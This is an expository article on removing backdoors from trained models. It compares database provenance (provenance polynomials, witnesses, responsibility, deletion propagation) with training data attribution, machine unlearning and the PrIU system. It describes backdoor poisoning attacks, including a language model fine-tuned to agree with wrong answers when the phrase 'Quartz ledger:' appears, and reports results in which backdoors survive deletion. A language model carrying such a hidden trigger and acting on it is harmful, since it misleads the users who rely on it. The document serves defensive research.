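# Formal data provenance and training data attribution for removing backdoors

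## Backdoors, poisoned data and the two tasks of locating and removing

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. An attacker can plant a backdoor without modifying the model directly, by inserting or altering training examples to change how the trained model behaves. These are called poisoned examples. An obvious remedy is to find the poisoned examples, delete them, and recover the model that training would have produced without them.

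Two research fields are relevant to this remedy. Database researchers study provenance, the record of which inputs an output came from, and for many queries they can calculate exactly how deleting an input changes the result. Machine learning researchers study training data attribution, which scores training examples by how much they contributed to a particular model behavior. These scores are mostly estimates, because training is a much more complicated computation than a query.

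### Training as a function of the data

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, an early paper on backdoors, write training as a search for the parameters Θ that make the total loss on the training set as small as possible:

Θ* = argmin over Θ of Σ_i L(F_Θ(x_i), z_i)

Here x_i is a training input, z_i is its label, F_Θ(x_i) is the network's prediction, and the loss L is a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the label. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network. In practice the training procedure starts from random parameters and takes many small steps. At each step it picks a batch of examples, computes the gradient of their loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

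θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η × (average gradient of the loss on batch t)

The number η sets the step size. Each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so when an example shifts the parameters slightly, it also changes the gradients of all later examples.

To reason about deletion, we can treat the whole training procedure as a function A that turns a dataset D into a model A(D). Deleting a set of examples F should then give A(D \ F), the model trained on the remaining data. But A is random, because it depends on a seed. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) explains that the seed determines both the initial parameters and the order of the data, so runs with different seeds produce different models even on identical data. Unless the seed is fixed, A(D) is a probability distribution over models, and deletion is equivalent to retraining only if it gives the same distribution.

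### A stop sign and a phrase

Gu and colleagues trained a detector on 8,612 images of US traffic signs. They poisoned the data by copying stop-sign images, pasting a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, and changing the label from "stop" to "speed limit". The resulting network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the poisoned images, so an owner who tested it only on clean images would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor. The drop was larger for clean speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9%. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

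Such a training run proceeds normally. The gradient steps lower the loss on poisoned examples just as they do on the others, and a network can easily fit mislabelled stop signs by learning that a yellow square means "speed limit".

The same trick works on text. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small language models to answer simple factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target answer to the user's suggestion. If a user wrongly suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, the model normally answers Lima, but with the phrase in front of the question it agrees that the capital is Quito. The model still answers about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, and testing would not reveal the phrase unless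 the tester had already guessed it.

Attackers can also insert a backdoor earlier, when a language model is trained on text from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) added training documents in which a trigger string is followed by random gibberish. The trained models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. A few hundred such documents were enough to cause this at every model size tested.

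### Three measurements

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. For the yellow square it was 90.3%. A successful removal need not bring this rate to zero, since a clean model also makes mistakes on triggered inputs. Gu and colleagues' network trained on unpoisoned data classified 90.0% of clean signs correctly but only 82.0% of signs with the yellow square on them.

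Recall and precision measure how well a search finds the poisoned examples. The examples that the search marks as poisoned are the located set. Recall is the share of all poisoned examples that are in the located set, and precision is the share of the located set that is poisoned. If 500 of 50,000 training images carry a trigger and a search marks 450 images, 400 of them correctly, recall is 400/500, or 80%, and precision is 400/450, or about 89%. Low precision wastes good data, and Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) point out in *Poison Forensics* that a false positive may also lead to a false accusation against whoever supplied the data.

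### What the defender has to do

Shan and colleagues also describe the defender's position. After someone notices a bad output, the defender has the input that produced it, the model, the training procedure and the complete training data, but does not know what kind of attack took place or how many examples the attacker poisoned. The output might also be an ordinary error, which the defender would have to rule out. Shan and colleagues leave aside attackers who edit the parameters directly. Deletion would not help against these attackers because there are no poisoned examples to delete.

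The defender now has two tasks: to locate the examples responsible, and to remove their effect from the model.

Poisoned examples are hard to locate partly because they work as a group. Shan and colleagues note that an attack usually needs a critical mass of poisoned examples, each of which contributes little. Removing one leaves the backdoor working, so testing examples one at a time may reveal nothing. Testing every possible group is infeasible because the number of groups grows exponentially with the size of the dataset.

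Removal is also difficult, mostly because it is expensive. Retraining from scratch without the poisoned data works, but the developer has to pay for the whole training run again.

### Why success at one task does not bring success at the other

Let P be the set of poisoned examples and F the located set. A removal guarantee ensures that, for any F, the procedure returns A(D \ F) or something provably close to it. It does not establish that F contains any of P. The defender wants A(D \ P), so they also need a location guarantee, which ensures that F contains P, or at least enough of P that what remains cannot sustain the backdoor.

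Retraining from scratch without the poison a defender has located fully removes the influence of that data, but the backdoor can survive if some poison was missed. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) manipulated 1% of the training data of several image classifiers, then retrained from scratch without the manipulated data that a defender had identified. Even when the defender had identified 80% of it, retraining did not remove the harm. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and assumed that the defender knew a tenth of the poison. After full retraining on everything else, the attack success rate was still between 76% and 100%, depending on the trigger.

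Removal can also fail after every poisoned example has been located. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) gave eight fast deletion methods the exact set of poisoned examples, with 100% recall and precision. None of the methods undid every kind of poisoning tested.

A low attack success rate can also mean that a backdoor is hidden rather than removed. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tried editing a single layer of the network, using only the known tenth of the poison. This cut the attack success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%, far lower than retraining did, but the earlier layers still carried the trigger. After an edit to the last layer, one training step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images raised the rate back to 76% or more, while the same step left a clean model at 1–2%.

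A defender can also delete too much. If F contains all of P along with many clean examples, deleting F removes the backdoor but may also lower the model's accuracy. Recall means little without precision, because deleting the entire dataset would also remove every backdoor.

### Exact, certified and heuristic deletion

Machine unlearning methods aim to remove the effect of given examples from a trained model, and they come in three grades.

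Exact deletion returns the same model, or the same distribution of models, as a specified retraining procedure run without the deleted examples. Retraining trivially qualifies, and Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) observe in *Making AI Forget You* that for many standard models it is the only way to remove someone's data completely. If a model depends on its data only through sums, however, one can use less computation by subtracting the deleted examples' share and solving again. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built image classifiers on this principle, and their method matched retraining in all 2,400 deletion requests, up to rounding error. But the version that guarantees exact deletion for every parameter reached only 49% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.7% for the ordinary network in their backdoor experiments.

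Certified deletion relaxes "the same" to "provably close". Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, give a definition for a single deleted record, and *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses the same notion of closeness for a whole set. Let M be the model that the deletion procedure returns. For every set T of possible models,

Pr[M ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D \ F) ∈ T] + δ

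and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities swapped. Small ε and δ mean that nobody can reliably tell the two procedures apart by looking at the models they produce.

Parameters close to those of a retrained model can still reveal that a deleted record was used in training. This is why removal is defined by close distributions, even though close parameters would be a simpler requirement. Guo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a linear model in which each training record has its own weight, which is zero if the record was absent from training and nonzero if it was present. A deletion method that shrinks the weight to almost zero leaves the parameters very close to the retrained ones, but anyone who inspects them can still see that the record was there.

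With small ε and δ, certified deletion removes a backdoor about as often as retraining without F would. Let T be the set of models with an attack success rate above 50%, and take ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001. If retraining produces a model in T 1% of the time, certified deletion produces one at most about 1.1% of the time. But if F missed most of the poison, retraining might produce a model in T 99% of the time. Applying the inequality to the models outside T then shows that certified deletion produces a clean model at most about 1.1% of the time, so the backdoor almost always survives.

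Heuristic deletion comes with no proof that it worked. A typical method takes a few gradient steps meant to push the model away from the deleted examples. Most fast methods for large neural networks are heuristic, including those that failed in Pawelczyk and colleagues' tests.

### Attribution and provenance

Training data attribution scores training examples by how much they contributed to a given model behaviour. According to *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026), its users have to choose the behaviour to explain, the training examples or groups that may get credit, and the measure of influence. The natural measure is the leave-one-out effect, which is the change in the behaviour when one example is removed and the model is retrained. Since training is random, a single retraining gives a noisy estimate, and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better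 Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) recommends averaging over many. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of 50 examples on a small text dataset. To avoid this retraining, most methods estimate the effect, often with influence functions, which use the derivative of the trained model with respect to the weight given to an example in training. Even a perfect leave-one-out score could be close to zero for every poisoned example, because the remaining poisoned examples may be enough to produce the backdoor.

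In databases, provenance means where a piece of data came from and how it got there, roughly as *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) puts it. Suppose a query lists all customers with an unpaid order, and the name Rivera appears in the result because one row in the customer table matches one row in the order table. Those two rows are enough to produce the name, and *Provenance in Databases*, a survey by Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), calls such a set of rows a witness. If Rivera has two unpaid orders, there are two witnesses, and deleting only one of the orders leaves the name in the result. The survey distinguishes why-provenance, how-provenance and where-provenance. How-provenance represents the derivation of each output row as a polynomial.

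Rivera's two orders behave much like redundant poison, since removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged but removing both changes it. In the database, however, the witnesses are explicit and usually small. In a neural network, every training example may have affected every parameter, so a list of everything an output depends on would be the whole training set.

Methods across this divide can be compared on five points: what the system records during the computation, what has been proved about the result of a deletion, which assumptions the proof needs, how much computation the method takes, and what happens to the backdoor. Plain retraining needs no record beyond the dataset and the training procedure. It is exact by definition, provided that the procedure can run again as before, and it takes a full training run. It removes the backdoor if the deleted set held enough of the poison,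 but it doesn't help determine whether it did.

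## Deleting a row from a database query

Database queries are simple enough that we can work out exactly how deleting a row affects the result. Suppose a company controls the doors in its building with three tables. Members lists who belongs to which team, Rooms lists which rooms each team may enter, and Passes lists who holds a personal pass, which opens every door. Each row gets a provenance token, a unique symbol that stands for that row.

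| Table | Row | Token |
|---|---|---|
| Members (name, team) | Dana, night shift | p |
| Members (name, team) | Omar, night shift | t |
| Rooms (team, room) | night shift, laboratory | q |
| Rooms (team, room) | night shift, storeroom | r |
| Passes (name, number) | Dana, 118 | s |

A query lists everyone who can enter at least one room. It matches members to rooms by team, keeps only the names, and adds the names of the pass holders. It returns Dana and Omar. But Dana should have no access to the building, so at least one input row must be wrong.

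Deleting any single row leaves Dana on the list. Without p, Dana still qualifies through the pass, and without s, through the night shift. Without q, the night shift can still enter the storeroom, and without r, it can still enter the laboratory. Every row therefore has a leave-one-out effect of zero, even though Dana is on the list only because of these rows.

### Lineage, witnesses and copied cells

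The simplest record of where Dana's entry came from is a list of the rows that contributed to it, {p, q, r, s}. This list is usually called lineage, including in *Provenance in Databases*. It excludes t, Omar's row. *Data Provenance* (Glavic, 2021) explains that lineage shows which outputs a deletion may affect, but not always whether they will disappear. If a query lists customers who have placed an order, a customer stays in the result as long as their lineage contains an order that hasn't been deleted. This test can fail when a query joins rows from two tables. After p and s are deleted, Dana's lineage still contains q and r, but Dana is no longer in the result.

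Why-provenance, which Buneman, Khanna and Tan introduced in *Why and Where*, also records which rows jointly produce an output. It consists of witnesses, which are sets of rows that are each enough to produce the output. Adding rows to a witness gives another witness, so there are many. Of the 32 possible subsets of these five rows, 22 put Dana on the list. Why-provenance therefore keeps only a witness basis, a smaller collection that the system can compute from the query. The basis includes every minimal witness, meaning one that is no longer enough if any row is removed. Dana's minimal witnesses are {p, q}, {p, r} and {s}.

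Where-provenance records the cells from which the query copied a value. The text "Dana" in the answer comes from the name cells of p and s. Someone correcting a misspelt name needs this information, but it leaves out q and r, even though two of the three minimal witnesses contain one of them. Where-provenance also depends on how the programmer wrote the query. One example in *Provenance in Databases* matches travel agencies to their tours by name, so the agency's name is in both tables. The column the programmer chose to display determines which table the name in the result comes from.

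### The polynomial pq + pr + s

How-provenance records the whole derivation. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, attach an annotation to every row and define how each query operation combines annotations:

- A join multiplies the annotations of the rows it combines.
- A projection, which drops columns, adds up the annotations of all rows that become identical.
- A union adds the annotations that a row has in the two tables.
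- A selection multiplies a row's annotation by 1 if the row meets the condition and by 0 if it does not.

The annotation 0 means that the row is not in the table.

For Dana, the join produces the row (Dana, night shift, laboratory) with the annotation pq and the row (Dana, night shift, storeroom) with pr. Dropping the team and room columns merges them into a single row (Dana) with pq + pr. The union with the pass holders adds s. The final answer is:

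Dana: pq + pr + s

Omar: tq + tr

These are provenance polynomials. Multiplication means the query used rows together, and addition means it had alternatives. Dana's polynomial has one term for each way of getting into the building.

Annotations can come from any commutative semiring, not only the polynomials. A commutative semiring is a set with an addition and a multiplication that are both commutative and associative, with 0 and 1 as their neutral elements. Multiplication distributes over addition, and anything times 0 is 0. Subtraction and division are not required. Green and colleagues chose these requirements because database systems routinely rewrite a query into an equivalent one that runs faster, for instance by changing the order of the joins, and this should not change the annotations. They proved that a standard list of such rewriting rules holds for annotated tables if and only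 if the annotations form a commutative semiring.

Polynomials are the most general choice. Once the system has computed them, we can replace the tokens with values from any other commutative semiring and get the annotation that the query would have produced with those values from the start. Replacing every token with 1 turns pq + pr + s into 3, the number of times Dana appears if the database keeps duplicates. *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (Bourgaux, Bourhis et al., 2022) uses a semiring whose addition takes the minimum and whose multiplication is ordinary addition. If checking the rows p, q, r and s against paper records takes 4, 1, 3 and 10 minutes, Dana's polynomial becomes min(4 + 1, 4 + 3, 10) = 5, the number of minutes it takes to check the quickest complete derivation.

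Two equivalent queries can give different polynomials if one of them contains a redundant step. In an example from *Provenance in Databases*, a query that copies a table annotates one output row with a. An equivalent query that needlessly joins the table to itself annotates the same row with a² + ab, where a² means that the query used row a twice. But both polynomials become 0 when row a is deleted (a = 0), and neither does when only row b is deleted (b = 0). Equivalent queries always have the same minimal witnesses, and in this example the only one is {a}.

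### Setting deleted tokens to zero

Let D be the database, F any set of rows to delete, and h the substitution that replaces every token in F by 0 and leaves the other tokens alone. For every positive query Q, which is a query built from selections, projections, joins, unions and the renaming of columns,

Q(D \ F) = h(Q(D))

Deleting rows and running the query again gives the same result as putting zeros in for those rows in the stored answer.

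This is a special case of a theorem of Green and colleagues, and the proof is short. Deleting a row is the same as annotating it with 0, so D \ F is h(D). The substitution also preserves sums and products, so h(a + b) = h(a) + h(b) and h(ab) = h(a)h(b), and it leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. A positive query builds all its annotations from sums and products, so substituting before the query gives the same result as substituting after it. The equation covers the polynomials as well as the names on the list, so the next deletion can start from the updated result.

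| Deleted rows | Dana: pq + pr + s becomes | Omar: tq + tr becomes |
|---|---|---|
| p | s | tq + tr |
| q | pr + s | tr |
| r | pq + s | tq |
| s | pq + pr | tq + tr |
| q, r | s | 0 |
| p, s | 0 | tq + tr |
| q, r, s | 0 | 0 |

The substitution takes little computation, but the polynomials take up space. A query that joins k tables of n rows each can produce up to nᵏ terms, although factoring often shortens the polynomials, as in p(q + r) + s.

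The terms of such a polynomial can't cancel each other out, because the coefficients are natural numbers. Dana's polynomial therefore becomes 0 only if every term contains the token of a deleted row, so a deletion removes Dana exactly when it includes at least one row from every witness. It must include s to break {s}, and either p or both q and r to break {p, q} and {p, r}. The minimal deletions are therefore {p, s} and {q, r, s}. Although one is smaller, both are minimal because putting any row back restores Dana.

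### Responsibility

The polynomial shows that four rows contributed, and an investigator may want to know which of them mattered most. Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, adapted a theory of causation by Halpern and Pearl for this purpose. A row is a counterfactual cause of an output if deleting it alone removes the output. Dana's entry has no counterfactual causes. A row x is an actual cause if there is a set Γ of other rows, called a contingency, such that the output survives the deletion of Γ but disappears when x goes as well. The responsibility of x is then

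ρ(x) = 1 / (1 + the size of the smallest contingency for x)

and a row that is not an actual cause has responsibility 0.

| Row | Smallest contingency | Dana's polynomial after deleting it | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | {s} | pq + pr | 1/2 |
| s | {p} | s | 1/2 |
| q | {r, s} | pq | 1/3 |
| r | {q, s} | pr | 1/3 |
| t | none | – | 0 |

Responsibility is a big improvement on the leave-one-out effect because it separates the four rows that matter from the one that doesn't. The leave-one-out effect was zero for all five.

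Provenance can't distinguish a forged row from a genuine one, because two different attacks can produce the same tables. In the first, Dana never belonged to the night shift, and an attacker forged both the membership p and the pass s. In the second, Dana really is on the night shift, but the night shift answers phones from home and has no reason to enter the building. Here the attacker forged the room permissions q and r along with the pass s. Since the tables are the same, the polynomial and the responsibilities are too. In the second case, the genuine row p has responsibility 1/2, while the forged rows q and r have only 1/3.

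The smallest deletion is also an unreliable guide to which records to remove. In the second story, deleting {p, s} takes Dana off the list, but it destroys a genuine record and leaves two forged ones, which still let Omar into the laboratory and the storeroom.

An attacker can also lower the scores by forging more rows. With three forged passes for Dana instead of one, the smallest contingency for each consists of p and the other two passes, so the responsibility of each falls from 1/2 to 1/4. Redundant poisoned examples lower each other's attribution scores in much the same way.

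Meliou and colleagues give an example with real data in which none of the top-ranked rows is wrong. A query on a film database lists the genres of all films by directors with the last name Burton. A user thinking of Tim Burton would expect fantasy and horror, and might be surprised to find "Musical". Four rows tie for the highest responsibility, at 1/3: the film *Sweeney Todd* and the directors David, Humphrey and Tim Burton. *Sweeney Todd* is Tim Burton's one musical, and all three directors are named Burton. The surprise came mostly from the ambiguous query. The ranking helped the user find this explanation, but deleting the top rows would have been a mistake.

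Investigators can use their own knowledge to declare some rows beyond suspicion. Meliou and colleagues then allow only the remaining rows as causes and as members of contingencies. If the investigator trusts the Rooms table, q and r are excluded, and p and s keep their responsibility of 1/2. If the investigator trusts the Passes table, no row is a cause, because s keeps Dana on the list whichever other rows are deleted. Trusting the wrong table can therefore rule out every forged row as a cause.

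### The difficulty of finding a smallest deletion

With four rows, one can find the minimal deletions by hand. An output of a realistic query may have thousands of witnesses, and finding them then becomes a serious computational problem, which database researchers call deletion propagation. *On Propagation of Deletions and Annotations Through Views* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2002) studies two versions of it. One is to find the deletion with the fewest rows, and the other is to find the deletion that removes the fewest other outputs. In the example, {p, s} is the solution to both, because it has two rows while {q, r, s} has three, and because it leaves Omar on the list.

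Choosing which rows to delete is easy for some queries. If a query contains no joins, every minimal witness is a single row, and removing an output means deleting all of its witnesses. If a query contains only selections and joins, each output has a single witness, and deleting any row of that witness removes the output. The choice is harder when a query combines joins with projections or unions, as the door query does, because an output can then have many witnesses, with several ways to break each one.

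For these queries, Buneman and colleagues proved that finding a smallest deletion is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Their proof uses the hitting set problem, which is to find the fewest elements that include at least one from each set in a given collection. A greedy method repeatedly picks the element that hits the most remaining sets. Its solution is larger than the smallest one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no polynomial-time method does substantially better in general.

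Chain joins, in which each table shares columns only with its neighbours, are an important exception. Buneman and colleagues turn each row into a pipe of capacity 1 and connect pipes whose rows match. Every path from one end of the network to the other is a witness, so the smallest set of pipes that blocks the flow is a smallest deletion. Fast algorithms for finding such a set have existed for decades. In the part of the door query that joins Members to Rooms, both of Dana's paths run through p, so cutting p is enough.

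Avoiding side effects can be hard even for small queries. Suppose one table assigns users to groups, another assigns files to groups, and a query lists which users can read which files. It is NP-hard to decide whether deleting rows from these tables can remove a given user–file pair from the result without removing any others.

Responsibility can be similarly hard to compute, since it depends on a smallest contingency. Meliou and colleagues assume that the query stays fixed while the database grows. Computing all the actual causes of an output then takes polynomial time for a conjunctive query, which is built from selections, joins and projections. Computing their responsibilities takes polynomial time for some conjunctive queries and is NP-hard for others. For unions of conjunctive queries, such as the door query, *Query-Answer Causality in Databases* (2015) reports that deciding whether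 a row is a cause is tractable, but deciding whether its responsibility exceeds a given bound is NP-complete.

These results are for fixed queries, so they don't contradict another theorem of Buneman and colleagues, that even deciding whether a row belongs to some witness is NP-hard. In that theorem, the query can grow along with the data, as it can in their hardness proof for smallest deletions. In practice people mostly run short queries on large databases, so the results for fixed queries are probably more relevant.

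NP-hardness also concerns the worst case, and many actual cases are easier. *Reverse Query Optimization* (Makhija, 2025) replaces specialised algorithms with a single approach based on integer programming, which optimises a linear formula over whole numbers. The approach covers smallest deletions, responsibility and many variants of deletion propagation. It solves both hard and easy cases, and provably runs in polynomial time on the classes already known to be easy.

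All of this difficulty comes from choosing what to delete. Someone who already has the set F only needs to set the corresponding variables in the polynomials to zero.

### Negation, aggregation and recursion

The deletion property covers only positive queries. Suppose the company adds a Blocked table and changes the query to leave out anyone whose name is in it. If Dana is in the table, the list contains only Omar, and deleting Dana's row from Blocked puts Dana back on the list. Setting variables to zero in a sum of products can only remove outputs, so ordinary provenance polynomials can't describe a deletion that adds one. Queries with negation need an extended form of provenance.

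Aggregation raises a different problem, which Glavic illustrates with a query that adds up the prices of five grocery items and returns $13.45. Deleting an item changes the total but doesn't remove it, so no row is a cause in the sense of Meliou and colleagues. Glavic suggests measuring each row's share of the total, which is about 7% for a $0.99 item and about 30% for a $3.99 item. Model training resembles this query more than the door query, because each step averages gradients over a batch. PrIU, a system for updating trained models after deletions, therefore extends provenance to matrix operations.

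Recursive queries, which feed their results back into themselves, can derive the same output in infinitely many ways. For example, a query that finds all places reachable from a given one on a map with loops can do this. Bourgaux and colleagues point out that the original definition then leads to infinite expressions and works only for semirings in which infinite sums make sense. They study several alternatives, including one that keeps only the derivations of minimal depth, as the query engine Soufflé does. This keeps the record finite but makes it unsafe for deletion, because a longer, unrecorded derivation may still produce the output after a deletion breaks all the recorded ones.

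*Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (Cheney, Ahmed and Acar, 2010) takes a more general approach that covers negation, grouping and aggregation. It gives each part of the input a colour and labels each part of the output with a set of colours. The labels are dependency-correct if changing the input only at colour c can change only the parts of the output whose labels include c. In the main example, a query computes average molecular weights of proteins, and one average is negative because someone recorded a weight of −700. The labels on that average identify the weights that went into it and the identifiers that the query used to match the tables, but not the proteins' names, which had no effect.

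Labelling every output with every colour would also be dependency-correct, so the labels are useful only if there are few of them. But no algorithm can always find the fewest. Given any two queries, we can build a third that returns true if the two give the same answer or if an extra input y is true. If the two queries agree on every database, the third always returns true and needs no labels; otherwise its answer sometimes depends on the input, so it needs some. An algorithm that always found the fewest labels could therefore decide whether any two queries are equivalent, which is undecidable for this query language.

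Cheney and colleagues therefore compute labels that may include irrelevant inputs but never omit relevant ones. For example, subtracting a table from itself always gives an empty table, but their method still labels the result with the table's colours. The labels also can't predict the result of a deletion. They show only that an output may change, so finding the new output requires running the query again.

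### The guarantees for removal and location

For positive queries, setting the tokens of any set of rows F to zero returns exactly what the query would return without those rows. This holds regardless of how many rows F contains, who inserted them, or whether they are redundant. The guarantee assumes that the system assigned the tokens before anyone copied the data. If someone had already copied row p into another table, the copy would have its own token and would survive the deletion of p.

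The polynomial also helps locate forged rows, but it guarantees only recall, not precision. If a row's token doesn't appear in an output's polynomial, deleting that row doesn't change the output, whatever other rows are deleted. So any forged row that helped put Dana on the list must be among p, q, r and s. A search that marks all four has 100% recall for this output, although it may miss forged rows that affect only other outputs. Its precision is 50% in the first story, where p and s are forged, and 75% in the second, where q, r and s are forged.

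Marking only the smallest deletion, {p, s}, gives perfect recall and precision in the first story, but a recall of one third and a precision of one half in the second. Deleting those two rows removes Dana from the list in both stories. To find out which story is true, the company would need information from outside the query, such as who entered each row or whether the night shift really works from home.

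## PrIU: provenance carried through gradient descent

For some simple models, each training step consists only of additions and multiplications, which provenance tokens can pass through. *PrIU* (Wu, Tannen and Davidson, 2020) attaches a token to every training example and carries the tokens through gradient descent for linear and logistic regression. To delete an example, one sets its token to zero, as in a database.

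PrIU deals only with removal. Wu and colleagues assume that someone has already found the bad examples, and they aim to compute the model that training would have produced without those examples.

### Tokens on vectors and matrices

Provenance polynomials have natural numbers as coefficients, while model parameters can be negative or fractional. PrIU therefore builds on work by Yan, Tannen and Ives (2016), in *Fine-grained Provenance for Linear Algebra Operators*, who use the polynomial as a label on a whole matrix of ordinary numbers. The notation p * A means the matrix A with the label p. Multiplying two labelled matrices multiplies the labels and the matrices separately:

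(p * A)(q * B) = pq * AB

Setting p to 0 turns p * A into a matrix of zeros, and setting it to 1 gives back A. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a parameter vector of the form

w = p²q * u + qr⁴ * v + ps * z

where u, v and z are vectors of ordinary numbers. Deleting r removes the middle term. With the remaining tokens set to 1, the new parameters are u + z.

### The annotated update rule

Linear regression predicts a number xᵀw, a weighted sum of an example's features x with the parameters w as weights. Wu and colleagues train it on small batches, with a penalty λ that keeps the parameters from growing too large. For a batch of B examples and step size η, one step is

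w_(t+1) = (1 − ηλ) w_t − (2η/B) Σ_i x_i (x_iᵀ w_t − y_i)

Collecting everything that multiplies w_t and adding the tokens gives the annotated rule, where W is the parameter vector with its labels:

W_(t+1) = [(1 − ηλ) I − (2η/B) Σ_i p_i² * x_i x_iᵀ] W_t + (2η/B) Σ_i p_i² * x_i y_i

Each token is squared because its example enters each product twice, once as x_i and once as x_iᵀ or y_i. The batch size B must also shrink when examples are removed from the batch. Semirings have no division, so dividing by an annotated count is only notation until every token is set to 0 or 1, which makes the count an ordinary whole number.

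For the same reason as with queries, substituting 0 for some tokens after training gives the same parameters as rerunning the same steps from the same starting point, with the corresponding examples removed from the batches. For linear regression, this is exact deletion with a fixed seed.

### Two training examples

Take two examples, (x = 1, y = 1) with token p and (x = 1, y = 3) with token q. The model has one parameter w and predicts xw. Let the loss be half the squared error, summed over the examples, so that the batch size drops out of the formula. A token will only ever become 0 or 1, and both numbers equal their own squares, so we can write p for p². With a starting value of 0 and a step size of 0.5, each step is

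w_(t+1) = w_t − 0.5 [p(w_t − 1) + q(w_t − 3)]

and two steps give

w_1 = 0.5p + 1.5q

w_2 = (1 − 0.5p − 0.5q)(0.5p + 1.5q) + 0.5p + 1.5q = 0.75p + 2.25q − pq

| Examples kept | 0.75p + 2.25q − pq | Retraining, after steps 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| both | 2 | 2, then 2 |
| only y = 1 | 0.75 | 0.5, then 0.75 |
| only y = 3 | 2.25 | 1.5, then 2.25 |
| neither | 0 | 0, then 0 |

The cross term −pq appears because the second step starts from a value that both examples have already changed. In that step, the gradient for the example with label 1 depends on the 1.5 that the other example added in the first step, which contributes −0.75pq. The gradient for the example with label 3 depends on the 0.5 that the example with label 1 added, which contributes −0.25pq.

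An example's effect therefore depends on which others are present. Deleting the example with label 3 lowers the parameter by 1.25 if the other example stays, but by 2.25 if the other is already gone. The two leave-one-out changes are −1.25 and +0.25, which sum to −1, but deleting both examples changes the parameter by −2.

A small change turns this into a backdoor. Let x be 1 when an input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, so that w is the model's response to the trigger. Clean examples have x = 0 and never move w. Suppose an attacker adds two poisoned examples with tokens a and b, both with x = 1 and y = 1. After two steps the parameter is 0.75a + 0.75b − 0.5ab, which is 1 with both poisoned examples and 0.75 with either one. As training continues, the expression approaches

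a + b − ab

This equals 1 as long as either example remains, and 0 only when both are removed. The cross term cancels the effect of removing just one, so each poisoned example has a leave-one-out effect of zero, like each of the rows that put Dana on the list.

### Whether the expressions settle down

The parameters of a linear regression converge during training under standard conditions on the loss and the step size. Wu and colleagues call an annotated expression convergent if the vector next to every product of tokens converges. Their Theorem 2 shows that the annotated expression can fail to converge even when the parameters do.

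In the two-example case, the coefficients keep growing if we keep the powers. After two steps the expression is p² + 3q² − 0.25p⁴ − 0.75q⁴ − p²q², and after t steps the coefficient of p² is t/2. After 100 steps it is 50, and the coefficient of p⁴ is −1,237.5. With p = 1 and q = 0, the expression still equals almost exactly 1, the correct parameter, because its large positive and negative terms nearly cancel. A smaller step size slows the growth of the coefficients but does not prevent it.

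By Theorem 3, the expression does converge, in expectation over the random batches, if multiplication of tokens is idempotent (p² = p). The expression then records whether training used an example but not how often, which is enough for deletion. In the two-example case, each coefficient is now a combination of models trained on subsets of the data. For example, the −1 in front of pq is 2 − 0.75 − 2.25. Those training runs all converge, so the coefficients do too, and the expression approaches p + 3q − 2pq.

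### What PrIU stores

Even with p² = p, n examples can produce up to 2ⁿ products of tokens, which is more than a billion for 30 examples. PrIU avoids writing out the expression by storing two sums over the batch, Σ x_i x_iᵀ and Σ x_i y_i, for each step of a linear regression. To delete a set of examples, it subtracts their terms from the stored sums and reruns the steps.

With m features, a replayed step takes on the order of m² operations plus m for each deleted example in the batch, while a retraining step takes on the order of m operations for each remaining example. PrIU therefore saves the most time with large batches and few features. When there are many features, it compresses each stored matrix by keeping only its largest components, so the result is no longer exact.

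An optimised version, PrIU-opt, handles datasets with few features. For linear regression, it uses the full dataset instead of batches and computes the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the resulting matrix in advance. After a deletion, it updates only the eigenvalues, assuming that the eigenvectors have barely changed. This avoids repeating the matrix multiplications at every step but introduces another approximation, whose error grows with the amount of deleted data.

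### Straight lines for logistic regression

Logistic regression predicts a class. With labels −1 and 1, one training step is

w_(t+1) = (1 − ηλ) w_t + (η/B) Σ_i y_i x_i f(y_i w_tᵀ x_i), where f(z) = 1/(1 + eᶻ)

The function f is close to 0 for examples that the model classifies correctly with confidence, and close to 1 for confident mistakes. The parameters and their tokens appear inside an exponential in f, and the algebra of labelled matrices has no rule for exponentiating terms that contain tokens.

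PrIU replaces the curve with short straight lines. It divides the range from −20 to 20 into a million equal intervals and treats f as constant outside that range. On each interval f(z) is approximately az + b, and the step becomes

w_(t+1) ≈ [(1 − ηλ) I + (η/B) Σ_i a_(i,t) x_i x_iᵀ] w_t + (η/B) Σ_i b_(i,t) y_i x_i

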